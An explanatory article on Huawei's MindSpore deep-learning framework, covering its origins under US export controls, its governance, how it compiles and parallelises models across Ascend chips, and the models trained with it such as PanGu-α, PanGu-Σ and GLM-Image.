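# Huawei's MindSpore framework and China's push for AI software self-sufficiency

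## What is MindSpore, and why did Huawei build it?

MindSpore (昇思) is open-source software for building, training and running neural networks, like Google's TensorFlow and PyTorch, which came out of Facebook (now Meta). Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, phones and chips, released MindSpore in March 2020 and still leads its development. Huawei designed it around its own Ascend AI processors, though the first release also supported graphics chips and CPUs. Much of the interest in MindSpore is political, because the United States has restricted Huawei's access to American technology since 2019, and Chinese officials want an AI industry that could keep going if Washington withheld more.

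### What a framework does

A developer who wants to train a neural network usually describes the model in Python, specifying its layers, their order and a measure of error. The framework turns that description into work for hardware. CAICT, a think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, describes the steps in its *White Paper on AI Framework Development (2022)*. The framework first translates the description into a computational graph, whose nodes are operations such as multiplying two matrices ("operators") and whose edges carry arrays of numbers ("tensors") from one operation to the next. It uses automatic differentiation to calculate how the error would change with each of the model's weights, so that training can adjust them. It also rearranges the graph to save time and memory, splits it across chips when the model is too big for one, and passes each operator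 to the chip maker's own software.

CUDA is the lower-level software for Nvidia's chips. Huawei's counterpart for its Ascend chips is CANN, which consists of a library of ready-made operators and tools for writing new ones.

| Layer | On Nvidia chips | On Huawei chips |
|---|---|---|
| Model | any | any |
| Framework | PyTorch, TensorFlow, others | MindSpore, or PyTorch with an add-on called torch_npu |
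| Chip software | CUDA | CANN |
| Chip | GPU (graphics processing unit) | Ascend NPU (neural processing unit) |

Much of the confusion about MindSpore is over which framework a model was trained with. PyTorch programs can also run on Ascend chips, so a model trained on Ascend may not have used MindSpore.

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text or other data from a very large collection. Post-training is the shorter phase that then shapes it into an assistant or a specialist, and inference is running the finished model. In a mixture of experts (MoE), each token (a word or piece of one) passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so even a very large model can need only modest computation per token. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate used for the model's own computation. If a chip can do 256 trillion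 operations a second and uses 77 trillion of them for the model, the MFU is 30 per cent. The chip loses the rest while waiting for data from memory or other chips, for example.

### From the 2018 plan to the open-source release

Huawei (2018) announced the plan on 10 October 2018, at its annual conference in Shanghai. Eric Xu, one of the company's rotating chairmen, presented what he called a "full stack": Ascend chips at the bottom, then CANN, then MindSpore, then cloud services for application developers. He wanted one framework for every setting, from data centres to phones.

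MindSpore predates Washington's blacklisting of Huawei in May 2019, so it did not begin as a response to that listing. Huawei may still have had sanctions in mind. In spring 2018 the US government had cut off ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, from American parts for about three months, and Huawei's managers probably drew a lesson from that. Huawei also had an ordinary commercial reason. A company with a new chip has to give developers some way to program it, and TensorFlow and PyTorch had developed around Nvidia's hardware. With its own framework, Huawei could add support for a new chip feature without waiting for Google or Facebook to accept the change. The three goals Huawei stated in 2018 were easy development, efficient execution and adaptability to all settings, and did not include independence from America.

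Xu launched the Ascend 910 and MindSpore together on 23 August 2019. *Huawei Launches New A.I. Chip As Company Enters 'Battle Mode' To Survive* (Barrett, 2019) reported that the Commerce Department had given Huawei a second 90-day reprieve that same week, and that Xu told journalists the company was assuming its place on the blacklist might be permanent. The launch was mostly about performance. Huawei (2019) gave the 910 a peak of 256 trillion half-precision operations a second at 310 watts, and said that the chip with MindSpore trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, about twice as fast as "other mainstream training cards using TensorFlow". That comparison changes both the chip and the framework, so it doesn't show how much of the speedup came from MindSpore. Huawei also said that MindSpore needed 20 per cent fewer lines of core code for a typical language network. This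 figure concerns the framework alone, but it measures code length rather than speed.

Xu had promised to open the source code in the first quarter of 2020. Huawei released it on 28 March on Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting site, according to the company's *MindSpore Officially Goes Open Source* (2020). Chen Lei, the project's chief scientist and a professor in Hong Kong, announced the release. SiliconANGLE's *Huawei open-sources AI framework MindSpore to rival Google's TensorFlow* (2020) reports that the code was also on the American site GitHub, and lists Peking University, Imperial College London and the University of Edinburgh among Huawei's development partners.

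### Who runs it, and on what terms

The engineer most closely associated with MindSpore is Jin Xuefeng, its chief architect and the chair of its technical committee. According to his biography from MindSpore, he also heads the architecture and design department of Huawei's Central Software Institute and is chief architect of the basic software for Ascend chips. He previously worked on databases and 5G software. Because he is responsible for both the framework's development and much of the software it runs on, it is easier to tune the two together.

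All the project's code is under the Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone may use, change and redistribute it, even inside a closed commercial product, provided they keep the copyright and licence notices and mark the files they have changed. Contributors also grant users a licence to any patents their contributions rely on. Huawei cannot withdraw permission for versions it has already released, even if it stops publishing new ones.

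MindSpore's founding charter sets out who controls what goes into the next version. It borrows its structure from ONNX, an open format for exchanging models, which in turn borrowed from Kubernetes, Google's system for managing servers. A technical steering committee sets direction and decides on releases, by majority vote if it can't reach consensus. Special interest groups each own a part of the code, such as the compiler or the data-processing tools, while working groups handle questions that affect several parts. A contributor is anyone whose code the project has merged. After at least three months of activity, contributors can stand for election as approvers, who can merge other people's code.

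The charter allowed each member organisation only one seat on the steering committee. That rule no longer seems to hold, because MindSpore's page for the present technical committee lists 13 maintainers, and at least three of them, including Jin, work for Huawei. Others come from Chinese universities and state research institutes. The charter never limited the number of voters per organisation in the interest groups, so the organisation with the most active contributors can outvote the rest. MindSpore also has a community council, which Ding Cheng chairs, according to *昇思MindSpore AI框架下载量超1300万* (Cui, 2025). Despite this community structure, Huawei has not given up control of the project. That is common for company-led projects, and Meta controlled PyTorch for years.

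MindSpore is one of several software layers that Huawei has opened in this way. Others include openEuler, a version of the Linux operating system for servers, and OpenHarmony, the open-source base of HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system for phones and other devices. MindSpore runs on top of the operating system. Huawei gives away the software, other organisations build products on it, and more of the market comes to fit Huawei's hardware. IT Voice's *Huawei Developer Conference 2020 (Cloud)* reported that four Chinese software organisations announced commercial editions of openEuler at the same March 2020 conference. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* treats MindSpore, CANN and openEuler together as an alternative to CUDA.

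### What the United States has withheld

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before sending a listed company any goods, software or technology covered by US export law. This threatened Huawei's access to American components and chip-design tools, though 90-day reprieves reduced the immediate effect. The rule didn't cover most chips made abroad, so Huawei could still have its own processor designs made in Taiwan by TSMC, the world's leading contract chip maker.

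In May and August 2020, the United States extended its export controls on Huawei to chips that foreign factories make with American equipment or software. The May rule covered chips Huawei had designed, and the August rule covered nearly any chip bound for the company. TSMC, which had made the Ascend 910, stopped supplying Huawei that September, six months after MindSpore's open-source release. Huawei still had a framework for the Ascend 910, but it could no longer have the chip made at TSMC, whose factory it was designed for. Huawei later turned to SMIC, the largest chip maker in mainland China.

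In October 2022 the US extended its export controls from Huawei to all of China. China lost legal access to Nvidia's best AI chips, to much of the machinery for making advanced chips, and to the help of American engineers in using that machinery. A revision in October 2023 covered the slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the first limits. It restricts data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more, where the score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. In December 2024 the US added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need beside them. These rules hurt Huawei as a manufacturer but also gave it customers, because Chinese AI companies that could no longer count on Nvidia had a reason to consider its Ascend chips.

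The May 2025 guidance instead targets Huawei's customers, denying the company a foreign market. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, warned in *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) that Ascend chips "were likely developed or produced in violation of U.S. export controls". General Prohibition 10 forbids dealing in goods when one knows that such a violation has occurred, so using the chips might break American law. BIS presumes this for the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* notes that the list is not exhaustive. The warning also covers selling and financing the chips, and it applies to foreigners as well as Americans, according to Crowell's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*.

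The latest addition to the export controls took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power in data centres abroad that held chips they could not import. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, with an exception for commercial recommender systems. It also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts sales to American-owned buyers if the exporter reports them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also gives factories and packaging firms that handle chips for unapproved designers fewer ways to show that a chip is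 not restricted.

Huawei has kept producing chips through all this. It followed the 7-nanometre Ascend 910 with the 910B and 910C, and then the 950 series. Its September 2025 roadmap, which Forrester reproduces, scheduled the 950PR for early 2026 and the 950DT, which has faster memory for training, for the end of that year. Each does a quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, or 8,000 on the American scale. The 960 is due to double that speed in 2027, and the 970 to double it again in 2028. Huawei sells the chips in supernodes, large groups linked closely enough to program as one machine. In September 2026 it announced a supernode named after the 960, according to Associated Press' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that foreign customers could rent 950 clusters from 30 November.

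### Why code is harder to withhold

Each of these controls applies to something scarce, such as a factory, a machine, a shipment or a data centre with an owner. Published code is much harder to restrict, because anyone can copy it from a public website at almost no cost, and US export rules generally don't cover published software. PyTorch is also open source, so Huawei can download, modify and ship it regardless of the Entity List. China's draft export controls of October 2026 make a similar exception for AI technology already public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026).

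The exception has limits. Nvidia owns CUDA and can decide who gets it and on what terms. Even an open project depends on people and services that sanctions can reach. GitHub restricted accounts in Iran and Crimea in 2019, and in 2024 the Linux kernel project removed several Russian developers from its list of maintainers, citing compliance. A Chinese company cut off in this way would still have the code but would lose its say in the next version.

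The better argument for MindSpore is that it gives China influence over which hardware is well supported. Whoever runs a framework decides which hardware it supports first and best, and even a fast chip is hard to sell if the dominant framework supports it late or poorly. The argument that China needs MindSpore because America might cut off access to PyTorch is weaker than the same argument about chips.

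### What Chinese policy asks of a framework

CAICT made roughly this case in a 2022 white paper. It called frameworks the operating systems of the "intelligent economy" and compared them with Windows on Intel chips and Android on Arm, pairings of software and processor that shaped their industries for decades. It expected the pairing of framework and AI chip to do much to determine AI's technical direction. CAICT also acknowledged that TensorFlow and PyTorch formed a duopoly and that a considerable share of Chinese AI applications ran on these two American systems. PyTorch alone accounted for 58.56 per cent of the 2021 papers that used a framework.

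CAICT's remedies were mostly meant to increase adoption. It wanted stronger open-source communities, more cooperation with universities, support for large models and scientific computing, and a place for frameworks in the country's AI infrastructure. Some of this was under way. More than 100 universities offered MindSpore courses through a programme that Huawei ran with the Ministry of Education, and local governments building AI computing centres were mainly choosing MindSpore. CAICT also wanted standard interfaces for operators, to replace separate adaptation work for each framework and chip. This recommendation serves Huawei's interests less clearly than the others, because such standards would help Ascend run other people's frameworks but also make MindSpore easier to replace.

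The white paper is nonbinding advice from a state think tank. More recent statements from higher authorities say less about frameworks specifically. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software, and for a base of AI hardware and software under China's control. The State Council's "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025 call for breakthroughs in AI chips, a software ecosystem that makes them usable, and support for open-source AI communities. Neither statement requires a Chinese framework. A PyTorch program running through CANN on an Ascend chip would meet much of what they call for, so Huawei can support both PyTorch and MindSpore.

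## How does MindSpore turn a model into work for many chips?

Training a neural network means repeating one step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions for a batch of examples. In the backward pass, automatic differentiation calculates each weight's gradient, which is its effect on the error. A routine called the optimiser then uses the gradients to adjust the weights.

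### From Python code to the chip

A MindSpore developer writes the model as a Python class and can use the function mindspore.jit to mark the parts to compile. MindSpore can capture this code by parsing its source text, analysing the bytecode that Python produces from it, or running it and recording the operations. Each method produces a computational graph in MindIR, an intermediate format between Python code and chip instructions.

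The compiler then adds the backward pass by transforming this graph. MindSpore has a differentiation rule for every basic operator. For a matrix multiplication Y = XW, with dY standing for the gradient of the error with respect to Y, the rule is:

dX = dY · Wᵀ and dW = Xᵀ · dY

The compiler applies these rules in reverse order, from the error back to the first layer, and writes the results into the graph as new operators. PyTorch normally records operations as they run, then works backwards through the record. MindSpore's compiler has the forward and backward passes in one graph before anything runs, so it can optimise them together. For example, it can delete unused gradients or free a tensor's memory after the last operator that uses it.

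MindSpore also fuses small operators into larger ones. Each separate operator takes time to launch and usually writes its output to memory for the next one to read, so fusion reduces both launch time and memory traffic. In MindSpore's own test on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, fused operators improved training performance by 10 per cent.

MindSpore can then hand the whole graph to CANN. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes CANN as three layers plus a graph engine. The graph engine further fuses operators, schedules them and plans memory. The library layer holds ready-made operators and code for communication between chips. Below it, the runtime manages memory and execution, and the driver passes commands to the hardware. MindSpore can also bypass the graph engine and launch operators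 itself.

The Ascend 910C consists of two dies, or pieces of silicon, in one package. According to *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for these chips, each die has 64 GB of fast memory and 24 cores, each with one unit for matrix multiplication and two for simpler operations on lists of numbers. Good scheduling keeps both types of unit busy.

### Graph mode and dynamic mode

In graph mode, MindSpore compiles the whole model before running it. In dynamic mode, called PyNative, it runs one operation at a time and records each one so it can calculate gradients afterwards.

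Graph mode is usually faster, but the gain varies a lot. The MindSpore project reports a 57 per cent end-to-end speedup for Protenix, an open-source model that predicts protein structures, after compiling the model's core in advance. In its test on DeepSeek models, sending captured operators to the chip as a group cut the average launch delay from 30 to 10 milliseconds but raised throughput by only about 5 per cent, presumably because the chips spent most of their time on other things.

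Dynamic mode is easier to work with. A developer can print any intermediate tensor, stop at any line and use ordinary Python loops and conditions. In graph mode, the code can use only the Python syntax that the compiler supports, compilation delays the first run, and an error may appear far from the line that caused it.

MindSpore 1.x used graph mode unless the developer chose otherwise, while 2.x made dynamic mode the default. Later releases made dynamic mode more capable:

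- Version 2.5 improved its speed and added operations that reuse a tensor's memory instead of copying it, according to MindSpore.
- Version 2.6 let developers compile chosen functions with the redesigned mindspore.jit and leave the rest dynamic.
- Version 2.8, which MindSpore (2026) dates to 29 January 2026, let them control how long the model keeps intermediate results and attach their own behaviour to operators.
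- Version 2.10, out by August 2026, gave them three options for an intermediate result: keep it, recalculate it later, or move it to the CPU's memory. MindSpore notes that this doesn't require compiling the whole graph.

PyTorch has moved towards the same arrangement from the other side. It started out dynamic and added a general compiler in 2023.

### Splitting one multiplication across four chips

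Suppose a layer multiplies a batch of data X, of size 8,192 × 4,096, by a weight matrix W, of size 4,096 × 16,384, to get Y = XW. In 16-bit numbers, X takes up 64 MiB (about 67 million bytes), W 128 MiB and Y 256 MiB. Four chips can divide this work in several ways. In two especially common ones, each chip does a quarter of the arithmetic.

In data parallelism, the chips split X by rows. Each chip takes 2,048 rows and a full 128 MiB copy of W, and produces 2,048 rows of Y. In the backward pass, each chip can calculate W's gradient only from its own rows, so the chips have to add up their four 128 MiB gradients. Each chip then applies the same update, which keeps the copies of W identical, as MindSpore's *Native Distributed Parallel Architecture* explains.

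In tensor parallelism, the chips can split W by columns. Each chip holds only 32 MiB of W but needs all of X, and it produces 4,096 columns of Y. It can calculate the gradient of its own part of W without data from the other chips. But X affects every column of Y, so the chips have to add up four 64 MiB gradients of X before the backward pass can continue to the previous layer.

The column split seems better so far because it needs less memory for weights and sums a smaller gradient. In the usual ring method, each of four chips sends 1.5 times the size of the tensor, or 192 MiB for the row split and 96 MiB for the column split.

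This can change if the next layer needs Y by rows and the chips hold it by columns. Each chip then has to send 48 MiB, three quarters of its 64 MiB piece, and the same amount again in the backward pass. The row split has the same problem if the next layer needs Y by columns, as it does when its own weights are split by rows.

| Data each chip sends | X split by rows | W split by columns |
|---|---|---|
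| Summing the gradient | 192 MiB | 96 MiB |
| Total if the next layer takes Y by rows | 192 MiB | 192 MiB |
| Total if the next layer takes Y by columns | 288 MiB | 96 MiB |

If the next layer needs Y split by columns, splitting W is clearly better. If it needs Y split by rows, both options send the same amount of data between chips, but splitting X is probably faster as long as W fits in memory. This is because the chips can sum W's gradient while they continue the backward pass through earlier layers, whereas they have to wait for X's gradient to be summed before they can continue. *Alpa* (2022), a paper on a system that parallelises models automatically, treats the problem the same way, with several algorithms for each operator and an added overhead for converting between layouts.

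### How a few choices spread through the graph

A large model has too many operators for a developer to work out how to split each one across chips. Huawei's *PanGu-α* (2021) describes MindSpore's automatic parallelism, but at the time developers still configured the splits for the main parts of the model, and a search over all kinds of parallelism was still future work.

The shard interface requires developers to specify less. They give the number of pieces for each dimension of a function's inputs and, optionally, its outputs, and MindSpore derives the remaining splits. In the example above, the row split is (4, 1) for X and (1, 1) for W, and the column split is (1, 1) for X and (1, 4) for W. MindSpore can also use shard to run one part of a dynamic-mode model as a distributed graph.

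According to MindSpore's *Sharding Strategy Propagation Algorithm*, the software first lists the possible splits for every operator that the developer left open. It then calculates how much work it would take to convert tensors between each pair of connected operators. Starting from the developer's choices, it moves through the graph one connection at a time, choosing splits that keep this work low. If the developer had split W by columns, an activation function applied to each number in Y would be split the same way, because that requires no conversion. Where two fixed choices conflict, MindSpore keeps both and inserts a redistribution between them, such as the 48 MiB exchange.

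This method is quick, but a low-overhead choice at each connection may not give the best plan for the whole model. MindSpore's *Sharding Techniques* says that a new model takes several attempts, and that users need to understand both the algorithm and their model's parallelism. It recommends correcting a bad choice by setting another operator's split by hand. Google's *GSPMD* (2021) also spreads a few annotations through a graph, but it passes over the graph repeatedly in both directions and refines the splits as it goes.

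Since version 2.6, developers can turn on automatic parallelism for a network with one line of code instead of using a global interface with more than 25 settings. They still make some decisions themselves. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers, and MindSpore's *HyperParallel声明式并行能力解读* (2026) gives an example in which the developer writes code to delete the layers that each group of chips doesn't need.

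### The supernode

How long this traffic takes depends on the links between chips. In an ordinary cluster, chips in the same server communicate much faster than chips in different servers, so engineers often confine tensor parallelism to a single server. A supernode extends the fast links across many servers.

Huawei's CloudMatrix384 has 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 Kunpeng CPUs, also made by Huawei. Zuo and colleagues describe 12 racks that hold 48 servers, each with eight Ascend chips and four CPUs, and four more racks that hold switches. A network called the Unified Bus connects every processor to every other. They report that bandwidth between servers is less than 3 per cent below bandwidth within a server, and that going between servers adds less than a microsecond of delay. Chips can also read from a shared pool of CPU memory over the same network.

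Links between supernodes are about ten times slower than links within them, according to *HyperParallel-FSDP*, a paper by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) from Zhejiang University and Huawei. The best plan for dividing work among chips therefore depends on which chips share a supernode. In *HyperParallel*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) estimate that adapting a plan to a new model or cluster takes a senior engineer one to two weeks. Their Huawei team designed HyperParallel to automate much of this work.

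### The three parts of HyperParallel

Jin Xuefeng presented HyperParallel in December 2025, and MindSpore 2.8 included it a month later. At the launch, 环球网, a Chinese news site, reported gains of more than 20 per cent in training performance, 70 per cent in the length of text a model could process, and more than 15 per cent in the use of computing power. All these figures come from Huawei, and the published evidence for them is uneven.

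**HyperShard** keeps the plan for splitting a model in declarations separate from the model code, so developers can change the plan without changing that code. The developer describes the chips as a grid, names the grid's axes, and states which dimension of each tensor to split along which axis. If the four chips above form a 2 × 2 grid, the developer could split X's rows along one axis and W's columns along the other. Each chip would hold 32 MiB of X and 64 MiB of W, and send 96 MiB to sum the gradients. Zhang and colleagues claim that HyperShard cuts the time to parallelise a new algorithm to less than a day, but they describe no experiment. In version 2.8, much of HyperShard's dynamic-mode support was still in preview.

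**HyperOffload** keeps data that the chip doesn't need yet in the supernode's shared memory and fetches it in time for use. Graph mode makes these transfers much easier to plan. *HyperOffload* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei, reports that fetching data without such a plan increased the time from 5.5 to 15 seconds when running Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. HyperOffload adds fetching and storing to the graph as operators. The compiler then tries different positions for each transfer and chooses one early enough to avoid a delay but late enough not to fill the chip's memory.

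Zhang and colleagues report that a training step of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 5.2 to 4.08 seconds, a saving of 21.5 per cent. Liu and colleagues found the same maximum saving from the same baseline, but only when they emulated faster links between the chip and outside memory. At the 33.6 GB/s they measured, HyperOffload was about as fast as ordinary MindSpore. They also used a single server with eight chips, so the experiment didn't test a whole supernode.

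The evidence on inference is better. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3 with a sparse form of attention and moved its cache of earlier tokens off the chip. Peak memory use fell from 61.2 to 45 GB, and the longest text the model could process rose from about 71,000 to 123,000 tokens. Long inputs ran about 14 per cent faster. With short inputs, generating each token took about 25 per cent longer, though total time hardly changed. MindSpore's developers report an average training gain of more than 10 per cent in their own benchmarks, but they labelled HyperOffload experimental in version 2.8.

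HyperMPMD lets different chips run different programs. Usually, all chips run the same program on different data, which works well when every part of the model needs a similar amount of computation. A model that handles text, images and sound has parts of very different sizes, so some chips finish early and sit idle. HyperMPMD can give each part its own group of chips. It can also run training and text generation side by side in reinforcement learning, and overlap computation with communication inside a chip.

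Zhang and colleagues report that HyperMPMD trains models with uneven parts about 15 per cent faster and improves cluster use in reinforcement learning by 15 per cent. In mixture-of-experts models, they say, it overlaps 90 per cent of communication time with computation, up from 60 per cent. They put this communication at 17 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's running time. If that figure covers all the communication, whether overlapped or not, overlapping the extra 30 percentage points would save only about 5 per cent of the total running time. The paper gives no experimental set-up for any of these results.

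Version 2.10 included HyperParallel 1.0 and a faster version of Muon, an increasingly popular optimiser. Muon needs whole weight matrices, which conflicts with splitting them across chips. On 512 dies, MindSpore cut Muon's computing time from 2,700 to 450 milliseconds for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, mostly by preventing chips from repeating each other's calculations. Whole training steps sped up by less than a factor of six because those times cover only the optimiser. The most detailed large-scale test, by Sun and colleagues, ran on up to 384 chips, but it used HyperParallel's PyTorch version rather than the MindSpore one.

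### The tools around MindSpore

MindSpore Lite runs finished models on phones and other small devices, and Huawei builds it into HarmonyOS. It now also serves models in data centres, and MindSpore lists 100 models as supported there. Golden Stick shrinks models by storing their numbers with fewer bits. MindSpore Federated trains a shared model across many devices while the raw data stays on each one. MindInsight displays graphs and training curves. The science suites cover fields such as protein structure and fluid dynamics. MindQuantum is for quantum computing, and version 0.11 added a chemistry simulator that saves memory by considering only states with a fixed number of electrons, according to MindSpore's *MindQuantum 0.11.0 Release Notes*.

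MindArmour is a toolkit for security and privacy. To test robustness, it makes small changes to an input that are meant to cause a mistake. One standard method calculates the gradient of the error with respect to the input x, instead of the weights, and moves every pixel or other value slightly in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here L is the error and ε limits the size of the change. MindArmour measures how often such attacks succeed, and developers can add the altered examples to the training data to make the model more resistant. For privacy, it offers differentially private training, which limits each example's influence on an update and adds random noise, so the finished model reveals little about any one record. It can also simulate an attacker who tries to guess from a model's outputs whether a record was in the training data.

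MindArmour's releases appear to have stopped at version 2.0 in 2023, and the notes for MindSpore 2.6 and 2.8 don't mention it, so Huawei has probably stopped actively developing it. Its tests also address a narrower problem than aligning a language model. They mostly assume that the right answer is known, such as the correct label for a photograph, and check whether a small disturbance changes the model's output. Alignment concerns whether a model does what people intend in open-ended situations, where there is often no known right answer. A model could pass all of these tests and still deceive its users or help someone do harm.

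## Which models were trained with MindSpore, and what do they show?

According to its papers, Huawei used MindSpore to train two large language models, PanGu-α in 2021 and PanGu-Σ in 2023. There is less evidence of models trained with MindSpore after that. Huawei trained the 718-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra MoE with software built on PyTorch, and the best-documented recent MindSpore model, GLM-Image, is far smaller and comes from another company.

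| Model | Year | Parameters | Chips | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | 2021 | 207 billion | 2,048 Ascend 910 | MindSpore |
| PanGu-Σ | 2023 | 1.085 trillion | 512 Ascend 910 | MindSpore |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | 2025 | 718 billion | about 6,000 Ascend | Megatron and MindSpeed (PyTorch) |
| GLM-Image | 2026 | 16 billion | Ascend, number undisclosed | MindSpore for a 9-billion-parameter part |
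| TeleChat3-105B | 2026 | 105 billion | Ascend | unconfirmed |
| openPangu-2.0-Pro | 2026 | 505 billion | 1,024 Ascend 950 in a speed test | unconfirmed |

### PanGu-α and Pengcheng Cloud Brain II

*PanGu-α* describes three Chinese language models, with 2.6, 13 and 207 billion parameters. The largest, usually called the 200B model, was slightly bigger than OpenAI's GPT-3 from the year before. The team started with nearly 80 TB of raw text and kept 1.1 TB. About two thirds of that came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and most of the rest from e-books. The filters for web pages removed advertisements, near-duplicates and any page with more than three of 724 listed "sensitive" words.

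The weights of the 200B model alone took up about 750 GB, while an AI chip of the time had 30 to 40 GB of memory. The team therefore combined five techniques. It divided the model's 64 layers into 16 pipeline stages of four layers, with one server per stage, and split the matrices in each stage across the server's eight chips. Each copy of the model filled 128 chips, and 16 copies processed different data, using 2,048 chips in total. The team also split the optimiser's data across the copies instead of storing all of it in each one. The chips discarded many intermediate results and recalculated them in the backward pass.

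Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, fell from 19.3 for the smallest model to 17.7 for the middle one and 15.6 for the largest. All three were still improving when training stopped, and the team called them under-trained. The team had moved half of the 200B model's chips to other experiments partway through its training.

The PanGu-α benchmark tests covered only the two smaller models. With a few examples in the prompt, the 2.6B model beat CPM, a Chinese model of the same size, on 14 of 16 tasks. For the 200B model, the team published samples and judged about 90 per cent of its output acceptable in the genres it handled best, such as poetry and summaries. PanGu-α is therefore good evidence that MindSpore could run a training job on 2,048 chips in 2021, but weak evidence of the largest model's quality.

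PanGu-α used half of the 4,096 Ascend 910 chips in Pengcheng Cloud Brain II, a machine at the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. From 2021, city governments opened smaller Ascend computing centres, beginning with Wuhan. The Chinese Academy of Sciences used MindSpore at the Wuhan centre to develop Zidong Taichu, a model for text, images and speech. PyTorch support on Ascend was still immature, so these centres brought users to MindSpore who might not have chosen it otherwise.

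### A trillion parameters on 512 chips

Two years later Huawei trained a model five times as large on a quarter of the chips. *PanGu-Σ* (2023) explains how, and most of the answer is that each token used only a tiny part of the model. PanGu-Σ has 40 layers. In the top eight, Huawei replaced the usual feed-forward block with 640 experts of about 210 million parameters each:

8 layers × 640 experts × 210 million ≈ 1.07 trillion parameters

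Each token passes through one expert per layer, so processing it uses only about 13 billion parameters. Huawei copied the starting weights from the 13B version of PanGu-α, so every expert in a layer began with the same feed-forward block.

Most mixture-of-experts models learn which expert should handle each token, but PanGu-Σ used a fixed table. The type of text, such as Chinese or computer code, determined the group of experts, and a random assignment made before training determined which expert in that group handled each vocabulary item. This kept the load even and limited communication to chips that held experts from the same group. Developers could also extract the experts for one type of text and deploy them as a much smaller model. However, a word went to the same expert in a given layer regardless of context. Huawei's later Pangu Ultra MoE returned to learned routing.

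Sparse routing saves computation but not memory. Huawei estimated that a trillion-parameter model would need more than 32 TB of memory during training, or over 1,000 chips with 32 GB each. It offloaded the optimiser's data to the servers' ordinary memory and updated the weights on the CPUs. Moving all the weights and gradients between CPU and chip at every step was far too slow, so the team used a MindSpore lookup operator to select the experts that a batch needed, and moved and updated only those. Together with other optimisations, this made training 6.3 times faster than with plain offloading, at 69,905 tokens a second.

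That is still slow for 512 chips. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, which gives about 5.5 quadrillion operations a second for PanGu-Σ. By Huawei's specification, 512 Ascend 910s have a peak of 131 quadrillion, so the MFU was only about 4 per cent. Huawei had fitted the model into the cluster, but most of the cluster's computing capacity went unused. The run covered 329 billion tokens, with around 75 billion each of Chinese, English, mixed Chinese and English, and code, and most of the remainder in 36 smaller categories. At the reported speed it would have taken 54 days, but it took about 100, so the cluster must have spent a lot of time running more slowly or not training at all.

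Huawei compared the Chinese part of PanGu-Σ with ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a 260-billion-parameter model from the search company Baidu, on 16 Chinese datasets. The prompts contained no examples. PanGu-Σ scored higher on 11 datasets and averaged 64.6, against 60.7 for Titan. Five fill-in-the-blank tests account for about 85 per cent of the gap in averages, and Titan scored higher on both text classification tests.

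### GLM-Image and TeleChat3

Huawei has obvious reasons to use its own framework, so use by outside developers is a better test of its appeal. GLM-Image, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), generates pictures and is especially good at putting legible text in them. Zhipu AI's *GLM-Image* describes a 9-billion-parameter model that produces a sequence of tokens setting out the picture, much as a language model produces text. A 7-billion-parameter diffusion decoder then turns the tokens into an image.

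eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* reports that Zhipu's announcement named both Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers and MindSpore, and that Zhipu presented the model as trained entirely on Ascend chips. MindSpore's *智谱联合昇腾+昇思，开源首个自主创新算力底座训练的多模态SOTA模型* (2026) uses similar language in its headline claim, but its technical description is narrower: it credits Ascend and MindSpore with the data processing and training of the token-producing part, and does not say the same of the decoder. That part also started from GLM-4-9B, an earlier Zhipu language model, so the work on MindSpore did not include teaching it language from scratch.

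Zhipu's developers appear to have used dynamic mode, at least in part. According to MindSpore, preparing operators on several CPU threads while the chips worked sped up training by 20 per cent, and running communication alongside computation sped it up by another 10 per cent. DeepLearning.AI's *Refining Words in Pictures* notes that Zhipu did not disclose how many chips or how much computation it used, so outsiders cannot compare its efficiency with training on Nvidia chips.

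GLM-Image ranked first among open models on two tests of rendering text in images, CVTG-2K and LongText-Bench. On DPG-Bench, which tests whether a picture matches a detailed prompt, it scored 84.8 per cent, behind Alibaba's Qwen-Image at 88.3. It is a competitive specialist model, and its training shows that an outside company could do serious work in MindSpore. But it is too small to provide much evidence about training a frontier language model.

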